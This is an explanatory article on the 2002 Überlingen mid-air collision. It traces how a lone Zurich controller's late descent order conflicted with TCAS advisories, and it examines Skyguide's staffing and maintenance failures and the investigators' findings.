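# The Überlingen mid-air collision: when a controller and a collision-avoidance system gave opposite orders

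## The collision and the two systems meant to prevent it

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet north of Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance, killing all 71 people on board. One was a Tupolev 154 of Bashkirian Airlines, a Russian carrier, on a charter flight from Moscow to Barcelona with nine crew and 60 passengers, most of them schoolchildren from the city of Ufa. The other was a Boeing 757 freighter of the cargo company DHL, flying from Bergamo to Brussels with only two pilots on board. Less than a minute before the collision, an air traffic controller in Zurich ordered the Tupolev to descend to avoid the Boeing. As he finished speaking, the collision-avoidance equipment in the two cockpits instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew continued to follow the controller's order while the Boeing's crew followed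 their equipment, so both aircraft descended until they collided.

Germany's accident investigation bureau, the Bundesstelle für Flugunfalluntersuchung (BFU), led the inquiry, and its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) is the official account. The report draws on unusually good evidence. Investigators recovered the flight data and cockpit voice recorders of both aircraft, had Zurich's radio and radar recordings, and read out the memory of the Tupolev's collision-avoidance computer bit by bit. The crash had destroyed the Boeing's own collision-avoidance computer, but the Tupolev's also held altitude data from the Boeing. Investigators found no technical defect on either aircraft relevant to the accident, and no sign that the collision-avoidance equipment had malfunctioned when it gave an order that contradicted the controller's.

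### How controllers keep aircraft apart

A controller's basic duty is separation, which means keeping every pair of aircraft at least a set distance apart, either vertically or horizontally. Crews at cruising height set their altimeters to a common standard pressure and state their altitude as a flight level (FL), in hundreds of feet, so FL 360 is about 36,000 feet. The vertical minimum at these levels was 1,000 feet. The horizontal minimum on Zurich's radar was normally 5 nautical miles (NM), a little over 9 kilometres, but it rose to 7 NM in fallback mode, a reduced radar display that the controllers had to use that night because of maintenance work.

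Two aircraft at the same level may therefore cross, provided that one passes well ahead of the other. The Tupolev and the Boeing were both at FL 360, on tracks that met at a right angle, and were going to reach the crossing point at the same time. The BFU puts their closing speed at between 702 and 718 knots, or about 365 metres a second. At that speed they would close 7 NM in about 35 seconds. A controller has to act before the aircraft are about to breach the minimum, because an airliner changing level at 1,000 feet per minute, the normal rate at that height, takes a minute to gain the 1,000 feet of vertical separation that would make the horizontal distance irrelevant. According to the BFU, the controller had to order the descent by 21:33:49 UTC (23:33:49 local time). He gave the order one minute after that, at 21:34:49 UTC.

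Crews must in principle obey such an order. The aircraft were over Germany, but Germany had delegated this airspace to Skyguide, the Swiss air navigation company, so Skyguide's Zurich centre was responsible for keeping them apart. One controller there was handling all the traffic alone.

Short-term conflict alert (STCA) is a ground system that warns controllers, by a mark on the radar screen or a sound, that two aircraft will soon be too close, in case they have overlooked the conflict. At Zurich, the visual warning came on 120 seconds before two aircraft were due to pass within 6.5 NM of each other with less than 750 feet of vertical separation. An audible alarm followed once the distance dropped below 6.5 NM. The visual warning would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the Tupolev and the Boeing collided, leaving ample time for an ordinary change of level, but it did not work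 in fallback mode.

An STCA alerts the controller to a conflict but leaves the choice of manoeuvre to the controller. The BFU did not list the absence of an STCA alert among the causes of the accident. The investigators held that air traffic control must be able to function where no such alert exists or where it has stopped working.

### Why there is a second system, in the cockpit

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency whose standards and procedures states turn into national rules, divides collision prevention into three layers. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook for pilots and controllers from the European air traffic management organisation, describes them. (ACAS is ICAO's generic name for airborne collision-avoidance equipment.) The first layer is planning, which means designing airspace to keep traffic apart and limiting how much traffic enters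 at once. The second is separation by controllers. The third is collision avoidance, for when the first two have failed, and EUROCONTROL adds that only providence remains after it. Collision avoidance relies on the controller on the ground, helped by the STCA, and on the pilots in the air. The pilots have their own eyes and the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), an onboard computer that tracks nearby aircraft and advises the crew how to avoid hitting them.

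Pilots once relied on sight alone to avoid other aircraft, but this works poorly at jet speeds. The BFU concluded that neither crew could have avoided the other by sight, even though the sky over Lake Constance was clear above the cloud, visibility was 10 kilometres or more, and the Tupolev's crew had apparently spotted the Boeing's lights almost a minute before the collision. In the dark, without visual references, a pilot cannot reliably judge another aircraft's height or path, and its apparent size hardly changes until the last few seconds.

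The airlines began work on a cockpit collision-avoidance device in 1955, and the US authorities joined them after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon the next year, killing 128 people. It took three decades to get such a device into regular service. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) booklet on TCAS II, the version that advises manoeuvres, prototypes from the late 1960s and early 1970s did well in staged encounters. But the FAA, which is the US regulator, and the airlines concluded that the prototypes would raise so many needless alarms around busy airports that crews would stop believing them. They also protected an aircraft only against others with the same equipment. The solution was to use the transponder, a radio unit that most aircraft already carried to answer ground radar.

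Designers deliberately made TCAS independent of the controller's radar, telephone lines and attention so that it would still work when air traffic control had failed. Überlingen showed the drawback of this independence. TCAS calculated its advice without taking the controller's instructions into account, and the controller could not see that advice because no automatic link to send it to his screen was yet in use. He could learn of it only if a pilot had time to report it by radio and the frequency was free.

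### A TCAS encounter, step by step

The TCAS computer transmits interrogation signals, and the transponders of other aircraft reply. It covers up to 40 NM ahead, 20 NM to either side, 15 NM behind and about 9,000 feet above and below. TCAS works out the other aircraft's distance from the delay of each reply and its bearing from a directional antenna, and the reply normally includes the aircraft's altitude. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

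From successive replies the computer works out how fast the distance is shrinking, and then makes one simple division:

time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed

John Morrel, a scientist at the Bendix company, proposed this measure in 1956, and it is still the basis of TCAS II. A warning set at a fixed time gives a crew the same notice against a slow light aircraft as against a fast jet, whereas one set at a fixed distance would give plenty of time against the first and very little against the second. The computer repeats the calculation every second and also compares altitudes, since two aircraft that will pass with enough height between them are no threat. The time thresholds vary with altitude. Above FL 200 they are 48 seconds for the first alert and 35 for the second.

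According to data from the Tupolev's computer, the two aircraft were closing at 718 knots over Lake Constance. They were 9.94 NM apart at the first alert, or 50 seconds' flying at that speed, and 7.11 NM apart at the second, or 36 seconds. Their altitudes differed by about 50 feet.

The first alert is the traffic advisory (TA). A synthetic voice announces "traffic, traffic" and the symbol for the other aircraft turns into a yellow circle. The crew should look for the other aircraft and get ready, but not manoeuvre yet. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study of the accident, explains that the traffic display is not precise enough to steer by and that nothing would coordinate the manoeuvre with the other aircraft.

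If the conflict persists, TCAS II issues a second alert, the resolution advisory (RA). The yellow circle becomes a red square and the voice announces "climb, climb" or "descend, descend", or in milder cases a limit on vertical speed. On the vertical speed indicator, a red arc covers the rates to avoid and a green arc shows the rate to fly, which is 1,500 feet per minute for a plain climb or descend advisory. TCAS II never advises a turn. On these two aircraft, the pilot had to switch off the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand. The designers allowed five seconds for the pilot to begin, followed by a gentle change of about a quarter of g. They expected crews to act without first asking the controller, and to tell him once they were free to do so.

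Crews have little margin for delay. Accelerating at a quarter of g, an aircraft needs about three seconds to reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If the crew begins to respond after the full five seconds, the aircraft will have climbed or descended roughly 700 feet by the end of the 35 seconds. Each further second of delay reduces that distance by 25 feet.

When both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two units coordinate their advisories by data link so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. If one crew follows its advisory and the other does the opposite of its own, both aircraft climb or both descend.

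After that the computer keeps recalculating. If the first manoeuvre is not creating enough separation, it can call for a vertical rate of 2,500 feet per minute, and the crew then have only two and a half seconds to respond. Under certain conditions it can also reverse the direction. Once the danger is over, the voice announces "clear of conflict" and the crew return to the level the controller had assigned.

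According to the FAA, safety studies found that TCAS would reduce near mid-air collisions by more than 90 percent but would also cause a few. Its protection depends on the crew responding as the designers expected and on the other aircraft not manoeuvring in a way that defeats the advisory.

The three layers can overlap, because TCAS may issue an RA before the controller has lost separation or just as he loses it. At the closing speed over Lake Constance, 35 seconds is about 7 NM, so the RA was due at almost exactly the controller's fallback minimum. Under the ordinary 5 NM minimum, it would have come about ten seconds before the controller infringed the limit. The BFU places the loss of separation and both RAs at 21:34:56, the same second the controller's first order to descend ended. A controller who notices a conflict late will be giving his instruction at about the time TCAS issues its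 own.

### Which aircraft had to carry TCAS

The United States was the first country to require TCAS. Congress passed the law after an airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, killing 82 people. The original deadline was the end of 1991, but Congress later extended it to the end of 1993. The rule applied to passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats flying in US airspace, including foreign ones.

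Europe followed with a requirement on 1 January 2000 for aircraft with more than 30 seats or a take-off mass above 15,000 kilograms. A transition period ran until 31 March 2001, with individual exceptions until 30 September. The requirement had therefore been in full force for nine months when the Tupolev entered German airspace. A second step in 2005 lowered the limits to 19 seats and 5,700 kilograms. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) keeps those limits for turbine-powered aeroplanes and allows either version 7.1 of TCAS II or a newer system, ACAS Xa.

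Russia did not require TCAS for domestic flights, but Bashkirian Airlines fitted it to the aircraft that it sent to regions where it was compulsory. The Tupolev therefore had the same TCAS model and software version as the Boeing. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to RAs in a simulator. The Tupolev's pilots had taken a course and passed a test, but the airline had no simulator with TCAS, and it told the investigators that the pilots had never received an advisory in flight.

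### The official causes

The BFU published its findings in May 2004. German law limits such inquiries to preventing future accidents, so the findings do not assign blame or liability. The BFU named two immediate causes. First, air traffic control did not notice in time that separation was about to fail, and it ordered the Tupolev to descend too late to secure the prescribed distance from the Boeing. Second, the Tupolev's crew followed that order and kept following it after TCAS had advised them to climb.

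The BFU also identified three systemic causes. Two concerned Skyguide. Its management and quality assurance did not ensure that controllers staffed all open workstations throughout the night, and for years they had tolerated one controller working through the quiet hours while the other rested. The third concerned aviation as a whole, which had adopted TCAS without properly integrating it into the rest of the system. The rules and instructions on its use, from ICAO, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines, were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory".

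That finding is in tension with the second immediate cause. If the rules did not make clear what a crew should do when the controller and TCAS disagree, it is hard to argue that the crew simply broke them. The BFU grants that the decision to keep descending is understandable from the point of view of the pilot in command, who bore final responsibility for the flight. The FAA goes further, saying in its summary that each crew was following procedures as it had been trained to, and that the accident came from the difference between the two. The German text does not quite support so mild a reading. It records that the Tupolev's operations manual treated air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions, but also prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an RA.

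## How one controller came to be working alone at Zurich

The order to descend came a minute late because the only controller in the room was busy with another aircraft at another desk. Skyguide had put two controllers on duty that night, and its manual divided the work between them. The BFU questioned the remaining controller four times, and he answered fully. The investigators used his account, his colleagues' statements and the recordings to work out how he came to be doing both jobs with less equipment than usual, and without knowing how much was missing. All times are in UTC.

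### The night shift

At night Zurich merged all its sectors into one, covering everything up to FL 600, and ran it from the desks of the southern sector. The manual assigned two controllers to a sector. The radar executive talks to the crews and keeps their aircraft apart. The radar planner looks further ahead. He compares the radar picture with the control strips (paper slips showing each flight's route, times and levels) and warns the executive if two aircraft will be too close where their routes cross.

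A planner would have had time to act on 1 July. The Boeing reached FL 360 at 21:29:50, and the Tupolev's crew reported at the same level 21 seconds later, when the aircraft were still about 64 NM apart. That left more than three and a half minutes to notice the conflict and order a normal descent. Noticing it required comparing the strips with the radar picture, because the printed routes shared no reporting point and controllers had since given both crews short cuts. The remedy was simple, since the Tupolev's strip already showed a descent to FL 350 planned a little further on.

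Skyguide once rostered three controllers at night, so that two could work while the third took a break. When traffic was light, the third controller's break unofficially grew longer. Staff shortages then cut the roster to two, but the controllers kept the long break. Once traffic thinned out, one of them went to a lounge and usually came back in the morning. According to the BFU, management tolerated the arrangement, which made night shifts more comfortable. It left nobody to notice the remaining controller's mistakes, and he could not take the prescribed breaks. The lounge was out of earshot, so he would have had to telephone his colleague for help and wait for him to arrive.

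The supervisor and the system manager, who looked after the technical equipment, normally went home at about 21:00. The controllers then took over part of their duties, although Skyguide had not trained them as supervisors. Two assistants handled telephone calls and flight-plan data but had no authority to control traffic.

Beyond the roster, Skyguide had no written rules for the night shift. It had rules for a controller working alone by day, the Single Manned Operation Procedures. These did not formally apply to the night shift, but the BFU used them to assess it. By day, two neighbouring sectors could not both be single-manned at the same time, the supervisor had to check the traffic in a single-manned sector frequently, and the controller had to be able to get help in time from the supervisor or another sector. At night no other sector was open, and the lone controller also acted as supervisor.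 The BFU did not accept that a colleague in the lounge was as good as one at the next desk. The colleague needed time to get there, and the controller would first have to overcome any reluctance to disturb his rest.

Zurich also let one controller work alone during the day, with more safeguards than on the ordinary night shift. After two incidents in which aircraft came too close while one controller was working alone, the Swiss investigators and the Swiss regulator, the Federal Office of Civil Aviation (FOCA), both expressed concern about the daytime practice. Zurich replied that it was common in Europe and elsewhere. Nobody carried out an objective risk assessment, and the two sides were still discussing the matter when the Tupolev and the Boeing collided.

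The controller had already had an incident while working alone. He was 35, had trained in Copenhagen and had worked at Zurich since 1995, and his colleagues and supervisors considered him competent. In May 2001 he misjudged the separation needed for an aircraft to change level across another's path. The Swiss investigators attributed the incident partly to that error, and the lack of a second controller to monitor the traffic made it worse. Skyguide discussed the incident with him for half an hour and kept no record. It also added a scale bar to every radar screen to help controllers judge distances. The BFU did not see the incident as a reason to doubt his ability, but it did see a weakness in the system, because nobody was there to catch his mistake in either the incident or the collision.

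### Maintenance work in the control room

Skyguide had planned to redraw its upper airspace sectors that same night. This meant altering the flight-plan computer, which affected the radar display, the telephones and several other systems. Ten technicians, five or six of them in the control room, were due to start at 21:00 and work for about six hours.

Two written instructions described the new sectors but did not list the effects on the controllers' equipment. A memorandum of 25 June mentioned fallback mode without explaining that the controllers would lose the visual STCA and the automatic matching of flight plans to radar targets. It did not mention the telephone shutdown. Neither controller had read any of these documents, although the roster allowed ten minutes a day for reading. The BFU considers this lapse relatively insignificant, because the documents would not have told them what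 they needed to know. The departing supervisor mentioned the work only in general terms and thought the details were the system manager's responsibility. The system manager also briefed them, but did not explain what disconnecting the main radar computer would mean.

At 21:13 the technicians began switching the desks to fallback mode. The controller remembered the larger horizontal separation minimum but did not know that the visual short-term conflict alert (STCA) was off, and nothing on the screen indicated it. He also lost the scale bar, the only technical change Skyguide had made in response to his incident the year before. At about 21:15 his colleague went to rest, with no reason to think the night was unusual, and one of the assistants followed about ten minutes later.

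The technicians then asked to switch off the direct telephone lines to the neighbouring centres. The controller refused at first because he needed them. A few minutes later the departing system manager asked again, saying that the lines would be back in about 15 minutes and that a backup system using the public network was available. The controller then agreed, and after 21:23 he had only the backup. The direct lines were technically working again at 21:34:37, within the estimated time, but in the meantime the backup developed a fault. The backup also could not receive calls arriving on the direct lines. Nobody warned the neighbouring centres of the shutdown. Skyguide's manual required a warning but did not assign the task to anyone.

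Several people in the room could have helped. Besides the technicians, the BFU lists a manager assigned to support the controller, an extra system manager, and a controller assigned to help the technicians. Nobody had explained their roles to the controller on duty. He assumed that the system manager's shift had ended as usual, and he mistook the technical expert who was there to support him for another technician. The expert wanted to step in when the telephone trouble began, but by then the controller had found a workaround himself.

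### The late Airbus

When the second controller left, neither man knew that a delayed Airbus A320 was on its way to Friedrichshafen, a regional airport on Lake Constance whose approaches Zurich handled. However, Zurich's computer had acknowledged the message about the flight at 21:11, about four minutes earlier. The BFU assumes that the paper strip for the flight was printed straight afterwards, but could not establish when the remaining controller noticed it.

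Skyguide's manual required a controller guiding an aircraft to its final approach to give it his full attention, because even a short delay in assigning a heading could leave the aircraft too far out of position to make the approach. Someone also had to watch the rest of Zurich's airspace, so the work needed at least two controllers.

The controller set up a second workstation beside the first and rolled his chair back and forth between them. Each workstation had its own radio frequency, so the Airbus's crew could not hear the crews in the upper airspace and sometimes transmitted at the same time as they did. He could not wear a headset while working both positions, so he relied on loudspeakers and desk microphones. The two screens showed traffic at very different scales, which made distances easier to misjudge.

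He also had to coordinate the Airbus's arrival with the Friedrichshafen tower by telephone. He tried the backup system seven times without success, and another number that an assistant found for him also failed. He considered passing the message through Munich, but finally decided to have the Airbus's crew call the tower themselves. He did not think of using the mobile phone at the supervisor's desk, and an assistant who knew about it did not mention it. The assistants told investigators that they avoided commenting on how controllers worked because some controllers felt it was not an assistant's place to do so.

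The BFU accepts that one controller could generally have handled the three aircraft safely, and it finds it understandable that he did not call his colleague back. By the time he realised how serious the telephone problem was, it was too late for his colleague to help. Yet the BFU also concludes that he could not carry out all his tasks safely. Both judgements can be right if the danger came less from the amount of traffic than from having nobody to notice when one task held his attention for too long. He could have seen the other two aircraft on either screen, but people who divide their attention tend to see what they expect, and he was not expecting a conflict at FL 360.

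### Warnings that failed or came too late

Several defences could still have alerted him to the conflict or shown him that his solution was failing. The table lists them in order; the collision occurred at 21:35:32.

| Time (UTC) | Seconds to collision | Defence or event | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 21:33:00 | About 150 | Visual STCA at Zurich | Unavailable in fallback mode |
| 21:33:24 | 128 | STCA at Karlsruhe | Worked, but Karlsruhe could not reach Zurich |
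| 21:33:49 | 103 | Latest time for an ordinary descent order | Controller was occupied with the Airbus |
| 21:34:37 | 55 | Direct telephone lines | Working again, but nobody told the controller |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | Controller's first order to the Tupolev | Came a minute late |
| 21:35:00 | 32 | Audible STCA at Zurich | Sounded once, and nobody noticed it |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | Boeing crew's report of a TCAS descent | Overlapped with a call from the Airbus |

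The visual STCA would have appeared on the screens of both workstations. In the BFU's view, TCAS would then not have needed to intervene.

Karlsruhe, the German centre responsible for the neighbouring upper airspace, was tracking the Boeing and could also see the Tupolev. When its alarm went off, the controller there alerted his supervisor and tried to telephone Zurich. Karlsruhe called eleven times between 21:33:36 and 21:34:45, and also used the priority button. The staff heard a busy signal at first, then a ringing tone. After the technicians restored the lines, Zurich's system logged three calls from Karlsruhe and one from Friedrichshafen, but the Zurich controller answered none. He was dealing with the conflict by then, and as far as he knew the telephones were still out of service.

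Even if Zurich had answered the first call, the controller would have had only 13 seconds to understand the warning and order the descent in time to preserve full separation. A slightly later order could still have made a large difference, because a Tupolev that began descending at the normal rate at 21:34:00 would have been more than 900 feet lower by 21:34:56, when the RAs came.

Karlsruhe could also have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, 121.5 MHz. Its staff did not consider this, because the rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller before acting outside their own area, and they could not reach him. The BFU defends them, arguing that a call from an unfamiliar centre would have confused everyone involved and that nobody could establish whether either crew was listening on that frequency. That defence relies partly on the coordination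 rule, which was no help when nobody could reach the controller.

When the controller turned back to the upper airspace and saw the conflict, he acted at once. The BFU criticises him for telling the Tupolev's crew to "expedite" when "immediately" would have conveyed the urgency better, and for not saying in his first message where the other aircraft was. Still, the BFU believes that his order, though late, would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted.

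The audible alarm then announced "conflict, conflict" only once. Later checks found no fault in it. Had the controller heard it, it would only have warned him of a danger he was already trying to resolve. On the left-hand screen he saw the Tupolev begin to descend and considered the problem solved. The Airbus's crew had just called for the second time, so he moved back to the other workstation. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, and the Boeing's descent did not show clearly until 21:35:24, eight seconds before the collision. The Boeing's crew had reported the descent by radio five seconds earlier, but both pilots started the call at once, which garbled the beginning, and the Airbus's call covered the rest. The BFU doubts that he could have found a safe instruction in the time left, even if he had understood that both aircraft were descending.

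### A safety policy without a risk assessment

Skyguide had existed in its current form for only 18 months. It took over from a state-run service in January 2001 and, without state funding, had to justify its economic performance. In October 2001 it adopted a safety policy that met the requirements of ICAO, EUROCONTROL and FOCA and anticipated some future ones. Among other things, the policy committed Skyguide to assessing how changes to its systems would affect safety.

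A new department, the Centre of Competence, was to put this into practice. It inherited experienced auditors but had no expertise in risk management, and Skyguide chose to develop that expertise in-house, which took time. Nobody told the centre about the work planned for 1 July, so its risk manager could not assess it. The last independent audit, in December 2000, had found no critical safety problems arising from breaches of regulations or directives. An audit of that kind could easily miss problems with the night shift, because very few written rules covered it.

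Europe had about 12 percent fewer controllers than it needed, and Skyguide often recruited fewer than it wanted. It held refresher courses once a year instead of twice, without comprehensive simulator training for emergencies. Controllers did not regularly practise working in fallback mode, and most of those the BFU interviewed did not fully know which functions it removed. Skyguide had an internal scheme for reporting incidents, but the BFU found that it did not work as a confidential way of identifying errors. Some controllers suspected that managers would use their reports to punish them.

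The BFU listed the missing risk assessment among its findings but did not name it as a cause. EUROCONTROL then asked Chris Johnson, a professor in Glasgow, to look for lessons that the investigators had not drawn. In his *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), he charted the events and the conditions behind them, and asked whether the accident could have happened without each one. He found that two of the BFU's 19 recommendations did not match any of its stated causes. One was about planning maintenance work, and the other called for telephone systems that reroute calls automatically when the main lines are off. He thought the stated causes should have included the failure to assess the risks of the upgrade before it began.

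According to Johnson, staff shortages delayed the Centre of Competence and the risk manager did not hear about the upgrade, so the instructions to controllers did not mention the loss of the telephones. He suggests that if the controllers had known about it, the second man might not have gone to the lounge.

Johnson also argues that planners should have considered the effect of losing several systems at once. Events at Karlsruhe support this. Its STCA detected the conflict that Zurich's screens could not show, but the same maintenance job had cut the line Karlsruhe would have used to pass on the warning. Someone assessing each loss separately could have counted on Karlsruhe to make up for the missing alert, and on the backup telephone to make up for the missing lines. Johnson wonders whether Skyguide could have done the work in stages, and finds nothing in the BFU's report to show that anyone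 had considered it.

Johnson disagrees with the investigators more directly on two points. The BFU held that fallback mode was good enough for safe operations if controllers understood its limits. Johnson calls this contentious and thinks it would be hard to defend in an industry such as nuclear power. He also objects to treating the number of controllers as the root of the problem, because overstaffing leaves people bored and inattentive. He wanted staffing to match the heaviest workload plausible on a given night. His warning against relying on headcount alone is fair, but it does little to excuse the practice at Zurich, which left nobody to catch an error even on a quiet night.

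Johnson considers the two earlier incidents with lone controllers missed opportunities, because EUROCONTROL's guidelines called for a risk assessment after such events. He concedes that Skyguide could have replied that it had looked into them and followed international practice. EUROCONTROL's safety management requirement also dated only from July 2000 and allowed three years for its introduction. The argument that Skyguide should have assessed the risks of the upgrade is stronger, because its own policy already required an assessment.

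Johnson admits that nobody can test whether an assessment would have prevented the collision, and that the available guidance was little help to managers dealing with such a complex combination of people and equipment. He still considers the lessons about safety management arguably more important for long-term safety than the conflict between the controller and TCAS, which had received most of the attention.

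### What changed afterwards

In July 2003 the BFU recommended that Zurich always have at least two controllers on active duty, with another for approaches to Friedrichshafen and more to cover breaks. It also called for a proper procedure for maintenance work, including reserve staff and timely information for controllers. In its final recommendations in May 2004, it said that controllers should be able to see when the STCA is unavailable, that its audible alarm should continue until someone acknowledges it, and that the radar picture should refresh at least every eight seconds.

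The Swiss government had meanwhile commissioned the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR to examine the country's aviation sector, including Skyguide and the regulator. The study came out in July 2003 and concluded that a "lingering sense of perfection" was no longer warranted, Swissinfo reported at the time. NLR later followed up with its *Post implementation audit of aviation safety management in Switzerland*. FOCA's *NLR follow-up study 2006* (2006) dates the audit to December 2006 and gives its subtitle as "On the way from the myth of perfection towards excellence".

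Skyguide accepted that it had not been running its controller training and safety management properly, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, an article on the BFU's final report. FlightGlobal commented separately that Skyguide had a safety system but ran it piecemeal, not as a closed loop in which lessons from incidents change how people work. By then Skyguide was using three controllers for the job one man had been doing on 1 July, as many as it had rostered for the night shift before the cut.

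## The last minute in the two cockpits

When the Zurich controller called the Tupolev at 21:34:49, its crew had been watching the Boeing on their TCAS display for about a minute and a half. The Boeing's crew probably first noticed the Tupolev seven seconds before the call, when the first TCAS alert, the traffic advisory (TA), sounded in both cockpits. The aircraft collided 50 seconds after the TA. Both cockpit voice recorders ran until after the impact, so the BFU could match most of what the pilots said to what they did with the controls.

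### Who sat where

Five men were in the Tupolev's cockpit. The captain, aged 52, sat on the left and flew the aircraft. An instructor, the airline's 40-year-old chief pilot, sat on his right and handled the radio. Bashkirian Airlines classed Barcelona as an airport in mountainous terrain, so each pilot had to fly there at least twice with an instructor. This was the captain's second trip. The navigator sat between the two pilots and slightly behind them, with the flight engineer behind the instructor. A copilot with no duties sat in a spare seat behind the captain.

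The airline's documents named the captain as pilot in command, while the Russian aviation ministry's named the instructor. The BFU concluded it was the instructor. The recording supports this, because he decided to descend and nobody questioned his right to do so.

His presence changed the roles of the other four, who normally flew together with the captain in command and the copilot next in authority. On this flight the copilot, who had nearly 7,900 hours of experience, had no controls in front of him and no clear place in the hierarchy. The captain was flying without his usual final responsibility. The BFU could not determine in detail how these changes affected the crew.

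The Boeing's two pilots had flown together throughout June. The commander, 47, had flown almost 12,000 hours. The copilot, 34, had flown 6,600, though only 176 of them on the Boeing 757, and he was flying this leg. At about 21:34:30 he handed over the controls and went to the lavatory, a cubicle at the back of the cockpit. The Tupolev was then 13.6 NM away. The pilots could set their display to show traffic out to 16, 8 or 4 NM, and investigators could not tell which range they had chosen. Procedures did not require them to keep watching the display. Four minutes earlier, they could have heard the Tupolev's crew report on the radio that it was at FL 360, but the report did not include a position.

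### From the first alert to the collision

The table combines the BFU's account with the transcripts in its appendices. The ranges and altitudes come from the Tupolev's TCAS computer, which stored a reading roughly every two seconds and rounded altitudes down to steps of 128 feet. Where no reading falls on the exact second, the table gives the one just before.

| Time (UTC) | Range (NM) | Altitude, Tupolev / Boeing (ft) | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
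|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 9.94 | 35,968 / 35,968 | | TA | TA; copilot away from his seat |
| 21:34:49 | 8.69 | 35,968 / 35,968 | Starts ordering the Tupolev to FL 350 | Instructor says "descend" at 21:34:54 | Only the commander can hear the order |
| 21:34:56 | 7.11 | 35,968 / 35,968 | Finishes the order | RA to climb; captain pushes the column forward | RA to descend; autopilot off about two seconds later |
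| 21:34:59 | 6.69 | 35,968 / 35,968 | | Copilot: "It says climb" | Starting down |
| 21:35:03 | 5.91 | 35,968 / 35,968 | Repeats the order | Discussion stops; instructor acknowledges at 21:35:07 | Copilot sees the Tupolev at 21:35:05 |
| 21:35:10 | 4.30 | 35,712 / 35,840 | | Descending | RA to increase descent |
| 21:35:13 | 3.91 | 35,712 / 35,712 | Reports traffic at "2 o'clock" | Instructor looks to the right | Descending |
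| 21:35:19 | 2.73 | 35,456 / 35,456 | Busy with the Airbus | Descending | Pilots report "TCAS descent" |
| 21:35:24 | 1.77 | 35,200 / 35,328 | | RA to increase climb | Descending |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | 34,890 / 34,890 | | Collision | Collision |

The text and appendices of the BFU report differ by a few seconds on the timing of some events, such as when the Boeing's copilot left his seat. Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* also identifies minor ambiguities and inconsistencies in the English version. None of the differences described here changes the order of the main events.

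The controller's first order lasted almost eight seconds and began seven seconds before TCAS advised the crew to climb. The instructor told the captain to descend before the controller had finished speaking, and the captain was already pushing the control column forward when the TCAS advisory came. The aircraft had barely responded. Its recorded vertical speed was about 150 feet per minute downwards, no more than the small fluctuations of the previous half-minute, and the flight data recorder shows the descent starting a second later. Even so, the crew would have had to reverse their decision to descend in order to follow TCAS. The BFU assumes that they would have followed it if the controller had not already told them to descend.

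From then on the two aircraft descended together. In the recovered data, their altitudes never differ by more than one 128-foot step. Fourteen seconds after the first RA, the Boeing's computer issued an advisory to descend faster. The Tupolev's computer issued an advisory to climb faster 14 seconds after the Boeing's, because TCAS units do not coordinate the timing of these stronger advisories. Neither computer reversed its advice, because the conditions for a reversal were never met.

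### "It says climb"

The copilot, who had no duties, spoke up for the RA. Three seconds after it sounded, he said, "It says climb." The instructor replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The copilot asked, "Descend?"

The instructor was also responsible for answering the radio, and he had not acknowledged the controller's order during this exchange. The controller, knowing only that the crew had not answered, repeated the order at 21:35:03. In the BFU's view, the repetition ended the discussion and confirmed to both pilots that they had decided correctly. The crew's disagreement about the RA probably delayed the acknowledgement, and that delay prompted the call that settled the disagreement in the controller's favour.

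The captain may have hesitated. At 21:35:02, six seconds after the RA, he pulled the control column back and the rate of descent stopped increasing. The BFU considered whether he was reacting to the RA or to the copilot, but concluded that he was moderating a descent he had begun rather sharply. Engine thrust stayed low, which is some evidence that he did not mean to climb, but the BFU thinks the instructor probably pulled the throttles back further a second later. The captain held the column back for about two more seconds, then pushed it forward again, and the descent steepened to more than 2,000 feet per minute.

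The BFU offers three possible reasons for the instructor's decision and says that it cannot tell which of them applied, or whether all of them did:

- He had great confidence in air traffic control and was not inclined to question its instructions.
- He had reservations about TCAS, and about whether an RA entitled him to depart from a controller's instruction.
- He did not know TCAS well enough to realise that it normally gives the other aircraft the opposite advisory.

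His only recorded explanation, "He is guiding us down", fits the first reason best, but it is too short to exclude the others. General distrust of the equipment seems unlikely, since the crew had been relying on its display to follow the Boeing. Doubt about its authority is more plausible because the manuals were unclear about priority. On the third reason, none of the crew is recorded as pointing out that the Boeing would probably be descending. Knowing this would have mattered most, because the crew could then have treated the RA as information about where the Boeing was about to go, not just as a second opinion about the Tupolev's path.

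As the controller was repeating his order, the Tupolev's navigator said the other aircraft was going to pass beneath them, but this did not change what the pilots were doing. The Boeing was starting to descend, and it was slightly lower than the Tupolev when they collided.

The BFU describes a fairly steep "authority gradient" in the cockpit, a large gap in standing that can discourage junior members from challenging a senior one. The instructor decided without consulting anyone, and the investigators thought his manner might have made the others less willing to voice doubts. The copilot objected too mildly to make him reconsider. When TCAS called for a faster climb at 21:35:24, the copilot repeated that it was saying "climb", and again nobody acted on it.

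Airlines use crew resource management training to teach captains to draw on what their colleagues know and juniors to speak up. The instructor was qualified to teach it and the captain had taken the course, but the copilot had not. Their training did not make up for the lack of time. The copilot had only four seconds, between his first remark and the controller's second call, to argue his case to the company's chief pilot.

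Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, thought the BFU should have examined the period before the TA more closely. In a dissenting statement printed in the BFU's appendices, it argued that the Tupolev's crew had the information to foresee a conflict but did not develop a shared understanding of it or anticipate the need to act. The crew had first noticed the Boeing about 27 NM away, with their display range set to 40 NM. Before the TA, the captain had seen its lights and read out the height difference as zero. The BFU's timeline shows no call from the crew to Zurich about the Boeing.

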